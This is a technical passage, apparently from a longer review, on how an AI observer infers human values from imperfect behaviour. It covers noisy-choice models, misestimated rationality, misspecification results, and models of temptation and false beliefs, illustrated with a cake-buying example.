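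An observer who used the percentages for the number of mistakes as likelihoods would favour the two-mistake function by 2.8 to 1, but the evidence favours the flawless one by 16 to 1. These odds differ by a factor of 45, the number of ways to make two mistakes. The factor 2^g in the derivation corrects for the number of policies at each score in the same way. This correction is easy to forget because knowledge about people usually comes as counts and averages.

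Each mistake that the observer explains away multiplies the likelihood by 0.8/0.2 = 4, a gain of two bits. The rule for exceptions also gives four bits for two mistakes, because going from 45 equally good patterns to one gains 5.5 bits and the correction for ability, log₂(10.7/30.2), subtracts 1.5. The exception for Fridays carries a penalty of five bits, so an observer who assumes this error rate still believes after two weeks that the woman cares about her weight. After three weeks the gain is six bits, and the observer decides that she wants the cake.

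Changing the error rate doesn't help. As long as it is below 50%, each choice is more likely to be right than wrong, so the flawless sequence is more probable than any other. Being unsure of the rate doesn't help either, because a sequence that is the most probable at every such rate is also the most probable when averaged over them. The same is true of the noisy-choice model, since no positive value of β makes a better choice less probable than a worse one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this as the standard model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model learns from people's preferences between its answers. The paper adds that developers usually treat β as one fixed number.

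### Choices that people usually get wrong

The likelihood falls only if flawless behaviour is rarer than a particular flawed pattern, not just rarer than all the flawed patterns together. In the ten-choice example, if the person still makes two mistakes 30% of the time, the likelihood falls only if she gets everything right less than 0.67% of the time. If she got everything right once in a thousand attempts, a particular two-mistake pattern would be nearly seven times as probable as the flawless one.

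A limit on her ability can have this effect, depending on how she responds to choices beyond that limit. Suppose two of the ten choices are too hard for her. If she guesses on them, she gets each right half the time, and counting one of those guesses as correct neither raises nor lowers a utility function's likelihood. This corresponds to c = 1. If instead she is drawn to the wrong option and gets each hard choice wrong 90% of the time, the likelihood can fall. Someone who plans only a few steps ahead may face choices like this, because an option that looks good for three steps may turn out badly on the fourth.

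The table compares the two people. The first has a 20% error rate on every choice. The second has a 20% error rate on eight of the choices and a 90% error rate on the other two. "One pattern" is the probability of making a given number of mistakes, divided by the number of patterns with that many mistakes.

| Mistakes | Patterns | 20% on everything: this many mistakes | One pattern | Two hard choices: this many mistakes | One pattern |
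|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.7% | 10.7% | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| 1 | 10 | 26.8% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 0.34% |
| 2 | 45 | 30.2% | 0.67% | 19.9% | 0.44% |
| 3 | 120 | 20.1% | 0.17% | 32.6% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 210 | 8.8% | 0.04% | 26.5% | 0.13% |

The last column has the shape the footnote describes. As the number of mistakes drops from four, the person looks more capable, and the likelihood rises to a peak at two mistakes and then falls. The most common number of mistakes is three, so even here, knowing where people's scores usually lie wouldn't tell the observer where the likelihood peaks.

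A likelihood that depends only on the score also discards most of the evidence. By that column, an average two-mistake pattern is 2.6 times as probable as the flawless one. If the observer knew which two choices were hard, it could work out that the pattern with exactly those two wrong is 81 times as probable as the flawless one. A two-mistake pattern with both hard choices right is less probable than the flawless one. So the falling likelihood is a rough substitute for knowing which mistakes people tend to make.

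Games provide good evidence that there is a ceiling on hard tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if AlphaZero can beat any human player at chess or Go, people can't be perfectly rational optimizers. AlphaZero's record shows that p(g) must fall for chess, but not that it shrinks by more than half per point. The paper adds that there has been relatively little work on inferring rewards from people with limited rationality, or on telling an inability to optimize from irrational beliefs.

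### The reading in the footnote's network

The derivation so far assumes that the person has values and serves them with a certain ability. In the scholars' own network, where values don't produce behaviour, the likelihood is just the probability of the noisy reading g′, without the factor of 2^g. If that probability is highest at a score of 6, the likelihood starts to fall as soon as the score exceeds 6, however gentle the peak.

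In the gym example, suppose the probability of the reading halves with every point between the score and 6, in either direction. Function B then loses four bits for its score of 10 and three more for its longer description, so A wins by 128 to 1. This matches the result at c = 2 in the earlier table, because both calculations express the same belief about the man's score. Before the observer knows anything about his policy except ξ, scores near g have a density of 2^(−g) in the network, just as they do for random policies. Multiplying this density by the probability of the reading gives the observer's belief about his score. Below 6 the two factors cancel, so the belief is flat. Above 6 both halve with each point, so the belief shrinks as 2^(−2g).

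The two accounts therefore agree as long as the observer sets the reading to 2^g · p(g). They differ in what "intelligent but not perfect" describes. If it describes how often people reach each score, p(g), the likelihood may still rise up to a perfect score, as it does for the person with the 20% error rate. If it describes the reading, the observer has already assumed that, beyond the peak, the higher the score, the more rarely people reach it compared with random policies.

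Error rates, exam marks and win records describe how often people reach a score. The knowledge the scholars wanted to encode appears to be of this kind, so it doesn't imply that the likelihood falls unless we add a claim about how quickly people become rarer as ability rises. The footnote's wording is still defensible as a modelling choice. But an observer who simply puts the likelihood's peak where people usually score makes the same mistake as one who treats the 30% for two mistakes as a likelihood.

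If the fall goes on for long enough, the observer also gives a person less chance than a random policy of reaching a high score by their own values. In the gym example with c = 2, the observer gives the man about a 0.04% chance of scoring 10 or more, while a random policy has a chance of about 0.1%. This makes sense for somebody with a habit, though it would be absurd for somebody who makes independent slips. A woman who cares about her weight but gives in every Friday is less likely to get through ten working days without cake than somebody who tosses a coin each day to decide.

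### Where to put the turning point

Whether a flawless record should make an observer doubt a proposed goal depends on how hard the record was to achieve. People do many things without a mistake. Almost everyone stops at almost every red light, so a driver's perfect record of stopping shouldn't make an observer doubt that the driver wants to obey traffic signals.

Chess allows a direct measurement, because computers have solved all positions with up to six pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) uses 24.6 million moves by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by strong tournament players, all from such positions. A move counts as a blunder if it worsens the result that the player could achieve with perfect play. The danger of a position is the share of legal moves that are blunders, which is also the probability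 that a player who moves at random will blunder. This share plays the same part as the random policies in the definition of g.

The difficulty of a position, measured by the share of possible moves that were bad, affected the blunder rate more than skill or time did. Within each group of players, raising that share by 20 percentage points increased the blunder rate more than a gap of several hundred rating points did. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90% of the moves were bad than weak amateurs rated 1200 did when 30% were. Amateurs rated 1200 with five to eight seconds left blundered less often when 40% of the moves were bad than amateurs rated 1800 with most of a minute left did when 80% were.

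The averages fit fairly well with a simple model in which an amateur is 15 times as likely to choose any given good move as any given blunder, and the tournament players are about 100 times as likely. The model implies that amateurs blunder 2.8% of the time when 30% of the moves are blunders and 37.5% of the time when 90% are. If the errors are independent, an amateur has about a 75% chance of getting through ten of the easier positions without a blunder, and less than a 1% chance for ten of the harder ones.

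Because success at an easy task earns fewer points, g already allows for this in part, but many easy successes add up. By the same model, five flawless moves in positions with 90% bad moves earn 16.6 points, and amateurs manage them 9.5% of the time. A run of 110 flawless moves in positions with 10% bad moves earns almost the same, 16.7 points, but amateurs manage it 44% of the time. No single turning point on the scale of g suits both. The human range of g in *PreDCA* has the same problem, since the range to expect from a person depends on what they were doing.

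The chess averages don't show a fall, because a factor of 15 or 100 in favour of good moves means that a good move is always more probable than any particular blunder. Random slips would produce the same pattern. But in several of the most common positions, Anderson and colleagues found that stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. They could not explain this as a deliberate sacrifice, because the player had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up. In these positions, an observer who expects stronger players to do better has the relation between skill and performance backwards.

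Ability also varies within one person from moment to moment. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, recorded 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and reanalysed data on 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their method lets the number of steps a person looks ahead change with the situation, whereas the standard method they compared it with assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. On episodes held back for testing, their method's most probable action matched the person's 64.7% of the time on the road and 71.8% on the highway, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for the standard method. Some of the improvement may come from the new method's flexibility, since it mixes several policies and fits the mixture to the participants' choices. Still, if people look further ahead in some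 situations than in others, one fixed ceiling per person would be wrong even on a single task.

The turning point must also move as the record grows. Suppose an observer fixes it at 73 points, the woman's score under Weight after 250 days. After 1,000 days of the same behaviour, that score is about 280. A likelihood that falls beyond 73 now counts against Weight as well and favours utility functions that she serves less well. More evidence of the same moderate self-control would lead the observer to think that she doesn't care about her weight.

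The scholars could choose these settings by looking for the turning point in the same trials on simple agents that they suggested for their other weights. But a value that works for simple agents on easy tasks may be far off for people on hard ones. The best value may also depend on how much data there is. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this for β in small simulated worlds. With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed a less reliable demonstrator than the real one, so an observer can't simply measure how reliable people are and use that number. The effect of the setting also changed as demonstrations accumulated.

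A falling likelihood also prevents the observer from learning about some real wishes. Suppose the woman never regrets her Friday cake. It is easy to buy cake when she wants it and walk past when she doesn't, so she makes no mistakes under her true utility function, the Friday function. An observer whose likelihood stays level or falls beyond the score she has under Weight will never adopt that function, even after ten years. This setting would protect her if the cake were a lapse, but here it makes the observer override what she wants.

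Finally, many wrong utility functions imply a moderate number of mistakes. There are 1,024 utility functions that each favour one ten-day sequence and deduct a point for every day that departs from it. The woman made no mistakes according to one of them, and two mistakes according to 45. If the likelihood peaks at two mistakes, all 45 tie for first place, and only the prior can separate them. They include "never buy cake" and "buy cake on Thursdays and Fridays", which implies that she wanted cake on both Thursdays and failed to buy it. With the likelihoods for the person with two hard choices, the Thursday-and-Friday function fits her behaviour 2.6 times as well as the Friday function, which implies that she did exactly what she wanted. The observer will prefer the Friday function only if the prior penalises the extra words about Thursdays by more than 1.4 bits.

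## What happens when the observer misjudges how rational people are

To use a likelihood that falls, the observer has to guess how capable people are. The noisy-choice model requires a similar guess about β, which sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Researchers have studied wrong values of β in simulations, in proofs and with a few real people. Many developers leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1.

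### Guessing too high or too low

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much a wrong β harms reward inference. They simulated people on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, with a reward function that assigned points to each colour. The observer had to infer the points from demonstrations (the person steers a route), comparisons (the person picks the better of two routes) or stops (the person halts a route at the best moment). It considered 1,000 possible reward functions and received five pieces of feedback. The researchers then worked out the best route under the inferred points and measured how far it fell short of the best route under the true points.

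They compared three observers. The first always assumed β = 1, the second knew the true β, and the third had estimated β beforehand. To make the estimate, the third observer watched the simulated person pursue four reward functions it already knew, and chose the β that made the person's behaviour most probable.

Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. When the person was much less reliable than β = 1 implies, the observer that assumed 1 did considerably worse than the other two, which performed about equally well. When the person was more reliable than that, all three performed about equally well. The longer preprint version, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), adds that underestimating β made the inferred points less accurate, but the routes chosen with them were hardly worse.

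In the bakery example, an observer that guesses β too high becomes confident before it has much evidence, while one that guesses too low learns slowly. This is because each Friday cake counts more against the Weight function when β is higher. Suppose the woman does care about her weight and has slipped on two Fridays. At β = 3, the observer already believes, at odds of 13 to 1, that she wanted the cake. At β = 0.3, it still believes, at odds of 18 to 1, that she slipped. If she really does want cake on Fridays, the observer with the low β needs twelve weeks to find out.

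Ghosal and colleagues similarly prove that after a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also claim that if the person never errs, the true reward function fits best at any β. Their proof of this claim omits the denominator of the noisy-choice formula, and the claim doesn't hold in general, because a reward function that favours the chosen action by a wider margin than the true one does can fit better.

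They advise underestimating β rather than overestimating it when its value is unknown. The 2026 simulations in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* are consistent with this advice, since assuming a less reliable demonstrator worked best with little data.

A low β also gives some protection against biases that the noisy-choice model doesn't describe. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, people who judged a route by its most intense moment, and people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about chance events. Estimating β helped with the first two biases. For people who had both, the preprint reports that an observer assuming β = 1 lost 37% of what the best route gains over a random one. An observer that estimated β lost 11%, and one with an exact model of the biases lost 5%, though the difference between 11% and 5% is well within the margin of error.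 With short-sighted people, an observer that assumed β = 0.5 instead of 1 also performed more like the one that estimated it, while one that assumed β = 5 did worse. But estimating β didn't help with optimists or pessimists. When their bias was extreme, no reward function combined with noisy choice came close to reproducing their behaviour.

Seven real people then used the same kind of grid. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which they could see on the screen. To make the demonstrations hard, the researchers ran the game at six steps a second and kept the marker sliding if the player pressed nothing. The comparisons had no time limit. Estimating β from four of the reward functions improved the inference of the fifth from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference with comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost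 perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001).

Seven people is a small sample, and they were pursuing points that the researchers had told them to pursue. An observer that wants to learn someone's own values can't calibrate β this way, because it would need to know those values first. It could calibrate β on a game instead, but somebody's skill at steering a marker is weak evidence of how well she keeps to a diet.

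### Why a comparison can tell more than a demonstration

A demonstration can give the observer more information than a comparison, because a demonstrator chooses among all possible routes and somebody who answers a comparison chooses between two. Ghosal and colleagues found that the observer learned more from demonstrations when the simulated people were reliable. When the people were very unreliable, the observer learned more from comparisons, even with the same β for both kinds of feedback.

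Suppose a bakery sells 100 products and a customer likes cake one unit more than each of the others. At β = 1, she picks cake from the full range 2.7% of the time, compared with 1% for somebody with no preference, so one purchase reveals very little. If the baker offers her only cake or a bread roll, she picks cake 73% of the time, compared with 50% for somebody with no preference. At β = 10, she picks cake from the full range more than 99% of the time. A single purchase from the full range then shows that she prefers cake to 99 other products, while a choice between cake and a bread roll shows only that she prefers cake to the roll.

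The observer does have to ask about the right pair of products. If it doesn't know which products matter to her, it may waste its question on two she likes equally. This happens more often when there are more possibilities, and in the preprint's artificial example it can make demonstrations more useful than questions again.

Milli observed that demonstrations work best early on, when the observer knows little, and comparisons work best later, for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues show that the best order depends on how reliable people are at each. In one test, the simulated people had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. An observer that assumed a β of 1 for both performed worse, mainly because it asked for the wrong kind of feedback. When the assumed β was too high for every kind, much of the error came from misreading the answers. Each additional kind of feedback adds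 another β to get right. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six kinds, including ratings and corrections, and people are unlikely to be equally reliable at all of them.

### Errors that only change the scale

With unlimited data, a wrong β can be harmless. Suppose the woman has a β of 3 and walking past the bakery is better for her by one unit, so she walks past 95% of the time. An observer that assumes β = 1 infers a gap of three units. It also triples every other gap, so it still ranks everything she might do in the right order. The wrong scale would matter only if the observer had to weigh her wishes against another person's.

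This follows from a theorem in Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Misspecification means that none of the models the observer considers is the true one. Skalse and Abate count the observer as successful if the inferred reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the person's true reward function. They prove that an observer who uses the noisy-choice model succeeds with exactly those people who behave like noisy choosers under some reward function that gives this same ranking.

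They also prove which changes to a reward function preserve the ranking. One is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. Another is to move reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward. A third is to add a bonus when the person enters a situation and subtract it, adjusted for discounting, when they leave. Any combination of these changes also preserves the ranking, and every other change alters it.

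People with any constant, positive β therefore cause no trouble, but a woman who cares about her weight and still buys cake every Friday does. Her choices look like those of a very reliable chooser with the Friday function, which ranks policies differently from Weight. A longer record of her choices can't fix this, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

The observers in the grid experiments, which received five pieces of feedback, couldn't make up for a wrong β by rescaling the points, because all 1,000 of their candidate reward functions had the same overall size. The observer at the bakery can't either, because every candidate it considers puts the better action ahead by exactly one unit.

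### Small errors in the model, large errors in the values

The noisy-choice model can be wrong about people in more complicated ways than having the wrong β. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model of a person's behaviour always leads to nearly correct inferences about their values. They measured the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's behaviour, which is zero when the two give every action the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. They measured the error in the inferred values by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters of the reward function.

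In the worst case, a small error in the observer's model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred values. Hong and colleagues prove this for any task with a continuous range of actions and any set of observations from it. The person's behaviour could match the model as closely as one likes, in every situation and for every reward function, and the squared error in the inferred values could still be more than half the largest possible.

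In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and her reward function depends on a single unknown, θ, which determines whether she likes low or high numbers. If she picks 0.9, a noisy-choice observer concludes that she likes high numbers. But suppose people who like very low numbers have a quirk that makes them a billion times as likely as the noisy-choice model predicts to pick from a tiny window around 0.9. If the window is a trillionth wide, such a person picks from it less than once in a thousand choices, so the model describes her almost perfectly. An observer who happens to see one of those rare choices still wrongly concludes that she likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the quirk has to affect exactly the actions that the observer sees.

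They also prove a more encouraging result under a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that people never choose a thing less as they come to value it more. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the divergence, where c is larger the more sharply people's choices depend on their values. So halving the divergence halves the limit on the error. Most ordinary behaviour seems to fit the condition, but some dieters are an exception, because caring more about their weight can make them so strict with themselves that they binge and eat more cake.

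The guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. Hong and colleagues calculate a limit on the divergence for people who care less about the future than the observer assumes. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and a person whose discount factor is 0.9 when the observer assumes 0.99, that limit is 360. By comparison, a model that gives 99.9% probability to an action the person takes only half the time has a divergence of 2.8.

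In all of their simulations, small divergences between the observer's model and the person's actual behaviour went with small errors in the inferred reward. In three small grid worlds, a person could settle for a nearby reward or risk a longer trip past lava to a goal of unknown worth. The simulated people were short-sighted or underestimated how often their moves would go astray. The researchers also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. There, the observer had to infer where the pad was.

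For the test with human data, ten people played Lunar Lander. The researchers trained a program to imitate their pooled play and treated the imitation as the true human policy. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The researchers then started from a near-optimal model of the player and gradually mixed in more of the imitation. As they did, the observer located the pad more accurately. This is encouraging, but the observer had only one number to infer, and every step moved its model straight towards the right answer, whereas researchers trying to improve a model of people don't know which direction that is.

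Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reject both the strong log-concavity condition and the squared-distance measure. They call the condition opaque and point out that nobody has shown it to hold under typical circumstances. They argue that squared distance doesn't capture what matters about a reward function. Tripling every reward produces a large distance without changing how the function ranks policies. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for cake are only 0.02 apart, yet one makes cake worth having and the other makes it worth avoiding. Their own measure first removes the differences that don't affect the ranking, so it is zero only if two reward functions rank all policies alike. Using this measure, they conclude that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors".

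The noisy-choice formula suggests how this can happen. Suppose a person avoids one mistake 99.9% of the time and another 99.999% of the time. At β = 1, the observer infers that she values avoiding the first mistake at 6.9 units and the second at 11.5. If she minds them equally and the difference comes from a habit, the observer overrates the second mistake by two thirds relative to the first, because of a difference in fewer than one choice in a thousand.

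Hong and colleagues show that in simple tasks with one unknown, better models of people usually lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate ask instead what an observer can guarantee when the reward function could be almost anything, which is closer to the situation of an AI system trying to learn human values. In that situation, accurate predictions of behaviour aren't enough to show that the inferred values are right.

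### How mistakes can reveal values

A woman who cares more about her weight than about cake and never makes a mistake will walk past the bakery every day, whether she adores cake or merely likes it. Her behaviour therefore doesn't show how much she likes it. If another woman gives in whenever cake tempts her strongly enough, the observer can learn from her lapses how much she likes cake, provided it knows that this is how she makes mistakes.

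Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that this advantage can be arbitrarily large. In one of their examples, a person chooses between an option worth 0 and an option worth some unknown whole number of units. A perfect agent always takes the better option, so the observer never learns how much it is worth. A noisy chooser with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth one unit, 88% if it is worth two and 95% if it is worth three. An observer who knows β can therefore identify the value from a long enough record of choices. An observer who doesn't know β can't tell whether a rate of 88% comes from someone with a β of 1 and an option worth two units, or someone with a β of 2 and an option worth one.

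Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They used 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the exact kind and degree of irrationality and saw records of 30 steps. It inferred the reward better from irrational people than from perfectly rational ones for every kind of irrationality except a distorted perception of gains and losses. However, the comparison used the most informative degree of each kind, which favours the irrational people, and many other degrees made inference harder.

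They found the same effect in a driving simulation where a car has to merge between two others. Four possible reward functions differed only in how much the driver cared about keeping up speed, so the observer needed two bits of information to tell them apart. The observer learned about 0.006 bits from drivers who planned seven steps ahead, because they all merged in much the same way. It learned 0.8 bits from drivers who planned five steps ahead and 1.0 from those who planned three. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed overtook the car in front by going off the road, while the others merged.

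An observer with the wrong model of how a person chooses can infer her values badly. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume noisy choice with β = 10, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person and kept its prior. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward because a larger one was more steps away than she could plan ahead. The observer concluded that she valued the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

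The observer at the bakery can also end up with less accurate beliefs than it started with. It starts by giving Weight a probability of 49%, but after ten weeks at β = 1 it is almost certain that she wants the Friday cake, which is wrong if she does care about her weight.

This seems to conflict with the finding that an estimated β helps even when people are biased. Part of the explanation is probably that Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10, which made the observer very confident. They also scored the observer by the probability it gave to the true reward function, a measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues counted only the points lost, and an observer can choose a good route even if some of its beliefs about the reward are wrong.

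The observer doesn't need a perfect model of the person's irrationality. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, knowing the right kind of irrationality was enough, even when the observer had the degree wrong. An observer that used the wrong formula for short-sightedness also did better than one that assumed noisy choice. The people were all simulated because nobody could have checked the observer's conclusions about real people's values.

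A more elaborate model isn't always safer. People who know that a machine is learning from them may choose actions that teach it what they want, rather than the actions that are best in themselves. Milli compared observers that assume people are teaching with observers that assume people are just choosing well. The simpler assumption was more robust, both in theory and in experiments with human data, when it was uncertain which kind of person the observer was watching.

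### Letting reliability vary with the situation

A single β implies that the person is equally reliable everywhere. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces it with a function β(s), which gives each situation s its own value. The probability of a route is then

P(route) ∝ exp(−Σ β(s) · cost(s))

where the sum runs over the situations along the route. The model can represent somebody who drives well on a motorway and badly in a car park. But the formula contains only the product of reliability and cost, so halving one and doubling the other changes nothing. From one person's behaviour, the observer can't tell whether she is careless in car parks or just doesn't mind scratching the car.

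Lerner's solution is to observe several people who have the same goal but differ in where they are reliable. He planned to try this on recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, but didn't complete the experiments. He reports only that the method recovered the settings of simulated agents in a small grid world. Even with many people, a weakness they all share would look like a shared preference. If everybody's self-control is worse on Fridays, the observer could conclude that they care less about their weight on Fridays.

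Ignoring such differences also distorts the inferred values. Suppose a slice of cake has a utility of −1 for the woman every day, but her β is 3 on Mondays and 0.3 on Fridays. An observer that assumes β = 1 throughout infers a utility of −3 on Mondays and −0.3 on Fridays. It would therefore choose for her to eat two slices on Friday rather than one on Monday, although she would prefer the opposite.

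If β(s) is positive, a woman who prefers walking past to buying cake will walk past more often than not, even on Fridays. To describe her buying cake every Friday, the observer would need a negative β for that day.

### What this means for a likelihood that never falls

The paper's main formula multiplies the prior by 2^g, where g measures how rarely a random policy does as well as the person's. The formula has no β, but it still implies an assumption about how reliable people are. Treating a Friday cake as a wish instead of a mistake raises the likelihood by the same factor as it would in the noisy-choice model at some error rate. The table gives that error rate for the bakery records. Under Weight, the woman's real error rate is 20%.

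| Length of record | Error rate implied by 2^g | Error rate implied by 2^(g/2) |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 14% | 29% |
| Two weeks | 12% | 27% |
| 250 working days | 8% | 23% |

If she does care about her weight, the 2^g rule overestimates her reliability, which is the more damaging error in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments. The gentler rule, 2^(g/2), corresponds to an observer who expects high scores to be rare but still prefers them. It underestimates her reliability at all three lengths, and an observer using it needs four weeks instead of two to conclude that she wants the cake. The experiments on β therefore support a likelihood that rises more slowly than 2^g. They don't test a likelihood that falls, because no positive β can produce one. Chan and colleagues' models of short-sighted people can, but only for choices where short-sightedness leads people to choose wrongly.

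## Models of people with particular biases and limited planning

The value of β describes how often a person makes mistakes but not which choices she gets wrong. The alternative is to model how the mistakes arise. The observer assumes a particular kind of *planner*, the process that turns a person's utility function into behaviour, including her mistakes. It then infers which combinations of utility function and planner would probably have led to what the person did.

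### Temptation on the way to the café

Evans and colleagues describe a person by her utility function, her beliefs about the world, how noisy her choices are, how steeply she discounts the future, and whether she foresees how that discounting will affect her plans. The observer starts with a prior over all of these and infers them together from her actions.

Their model uses *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. A larger k makes a person more impatient. Evans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a choice between $70 in seven days and $80 in eight. At k = 1, the $80 is worth $8.89 today and the $70 is worth $8.75, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. A week later, the $70 is available immediately and the $80 is worth only $40, so she takes the $70. Exponential discounting, which reduces the value by the same fraction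 for each day of delay, never causes this reversal.

A *naive* person doesn't expect her preferences to change, so she predicts her later choices from her current preferences. A *sophisticated* person predicts her later choices from the preferences she will have when she makes them.

Evans and colleagues' main example has a naive person, Alice, and a sophisticated one, Beth. Both prefer a vegetarian café to doughnuts. One doughnut shop is on the way to the café, and a second branch is slightly closer to where they start but in another direction. Each meal has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a meal can be pleasant at first and regretted afterwards.

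In this made-up example, doughnuts are worth 6 on arrival and −4 a step later, while the café is worth 2 on arrival and 4 a step later. Without discounting, the café is worth 6 in total and the doughnuts 2. The table shows what each meal is worth to Alice at k = 1 as she walks towards the café.

| Where Alice is | Nearer doughnut shop | Doughnut shop on the way | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.53 (4 steps away) | 0.43 (5 steps) | 0.69 (7 steps) |
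| After three steps | 0.31 (7 steps) | 1.00 (2 steps) | 1.07 (4 steps) |
| After four steps | 0.27 (8 steps) | 1.67 (1 step) | 1.30 (3 steps) |

Alice sets out for the café and still plans to go there when she is two steps from the doughnuts, but one step later she gives in. Beth knows that she would give in too, so she expects the short route to end in doughnuts and values it at 0.43. She values reaching the café by a nine-step detour that avoids both doughnut shops at 0.56, slightly more than going to the nearer doughnut shop, so she takes the detour. If the detour took eleven steps, the café would be worth only 0.47 and she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop.

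The noisy-choice model can explain these walks only as errors. If Alice wanted doughnuts, she went to the wrong branch, and if Beth wanted the café, she took the wrong route. With temptation in the model, an observer can estimate how much Alice values the café. If she is naive and her choices aren't noisy, the café's total utility must be between about 4.6 and 7.8, keeping the other numbers fixed. If it were lower, she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were higher, she would have walked on to the café. Evans and colleagues' program similarly infers that either Alice's choices are very noisy, or she is naive and likes the café slightly more than doughnuts.

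This kind of evidence could help with the woman at the bakery, whose purchases alone don't show whether she regrets the Friday cake. Suppose she starts taking a longer route home on Fridays that doesn't pass the bakery. An observer that accounts for temptation can infer that she is trying not to buy cake, while one that doesn't might conclude that she likes the longer route.

### How people explain the same walks

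Evans and colleagues tested the model by comparing its inferences with those made by people. In one experiment, 50 participants saw the same person make three trips. The person ate doughnuts on two of them and took Beth's detour to the café on the other. A model without temptation infers that this person prefers doughnuts and that the café trip was noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, and 54% of the participants thought the person did.

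That agreement is weaker than it sounds. The paper reports a 95% margin of 7 percentage points around the 54%, so the result doesn't rule out an even split. The true margin is probably wider, because for 50 people who each give one answer, one standard error is about 7 points and a 95% margin is about 14. The result does suggest that people don't just count choices, because if they did, nearly everyone would have answered doughnuts.

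In another experiment, 120 participants learned that the walker knew the area, and they saw two earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café. They rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the most plausible for Beth's. When 71 other people wrote their own explanations without this background, they mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or a plain preference. Some thought Alice didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop, and others thought Beth had been on her way to a noodle shop along the detour and found it closed.

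The model also ranked temptation lower in this case, because temptation produces Alice's walk only for a narrow range of utilities. Suppose the observer initially thinks the café's later utility could be anything from −20 to 20. Then only about 8% of naive people would take Alice's walk. A person with steady preferences who hasn't heard of the nearer doughnut shop would take the same walk whenever she prefers doughnuts, which is half the time.

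These experiments show that the model's inferences about preferences roughly match people's, but not whether those inferences are correct, because Alice and Beth are figures on a map with no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find a better standard than human judgement.

### Rational choices based on wrong beliefs

*Inverse rational control* attributes mistakes to false beliefs. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) suggest that animals often have a flawed picture of the world and choose what would be best if that picture were correct. They call such behaviour "rational but not optimal". Their method infers both the animal's rewards and its picture of the world.

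To infer an animal's rewards and beliefs from its actions, Kwon and colleagues train a neural network to act well under many combinations of the two, with the combination supplied as an input. They then search for the combination that makes the observed actions most probable. They can't observe what the animal perceived, so they average over the possibilities. They report that this method recovered the true combinations for simulated agents in a neuroscience task called "catching fireflies".

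*Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* applies a related method to experiments in which people follow a target on a screen. The method estimates how clearly they see the target, how much they want to avoid effort, and how their beliefs about the experiment differ from reality. This is feasible in a laboratory because the researcher controls the target and always knows how it actually moves.

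Outside the laboratory, the observer needs other evidence of what a person believes. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If the observer already knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake becomes the more likely explanation.

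De Font-Reaulx also thinks beliefs can reveal values a person has never acted on. If a woman gets a flu vaccination because she believes it prevents flu, an observer can infer that she wants to avoid flu and predict how she would feel about ways of catching it. An observer that treats being vaccinated as rewarding in itself can't make that inference. He supports this with argument and examples, not an experiment. He leaves open what an AI should do for somebody who smokes only because she wrongly believes smoking is harmless. Even an observer that has perfectly separated her beliefs from her values must still decide whether to serve her wish to smoke or her wish to avoid harm.

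### Planning a little, acting and planning again

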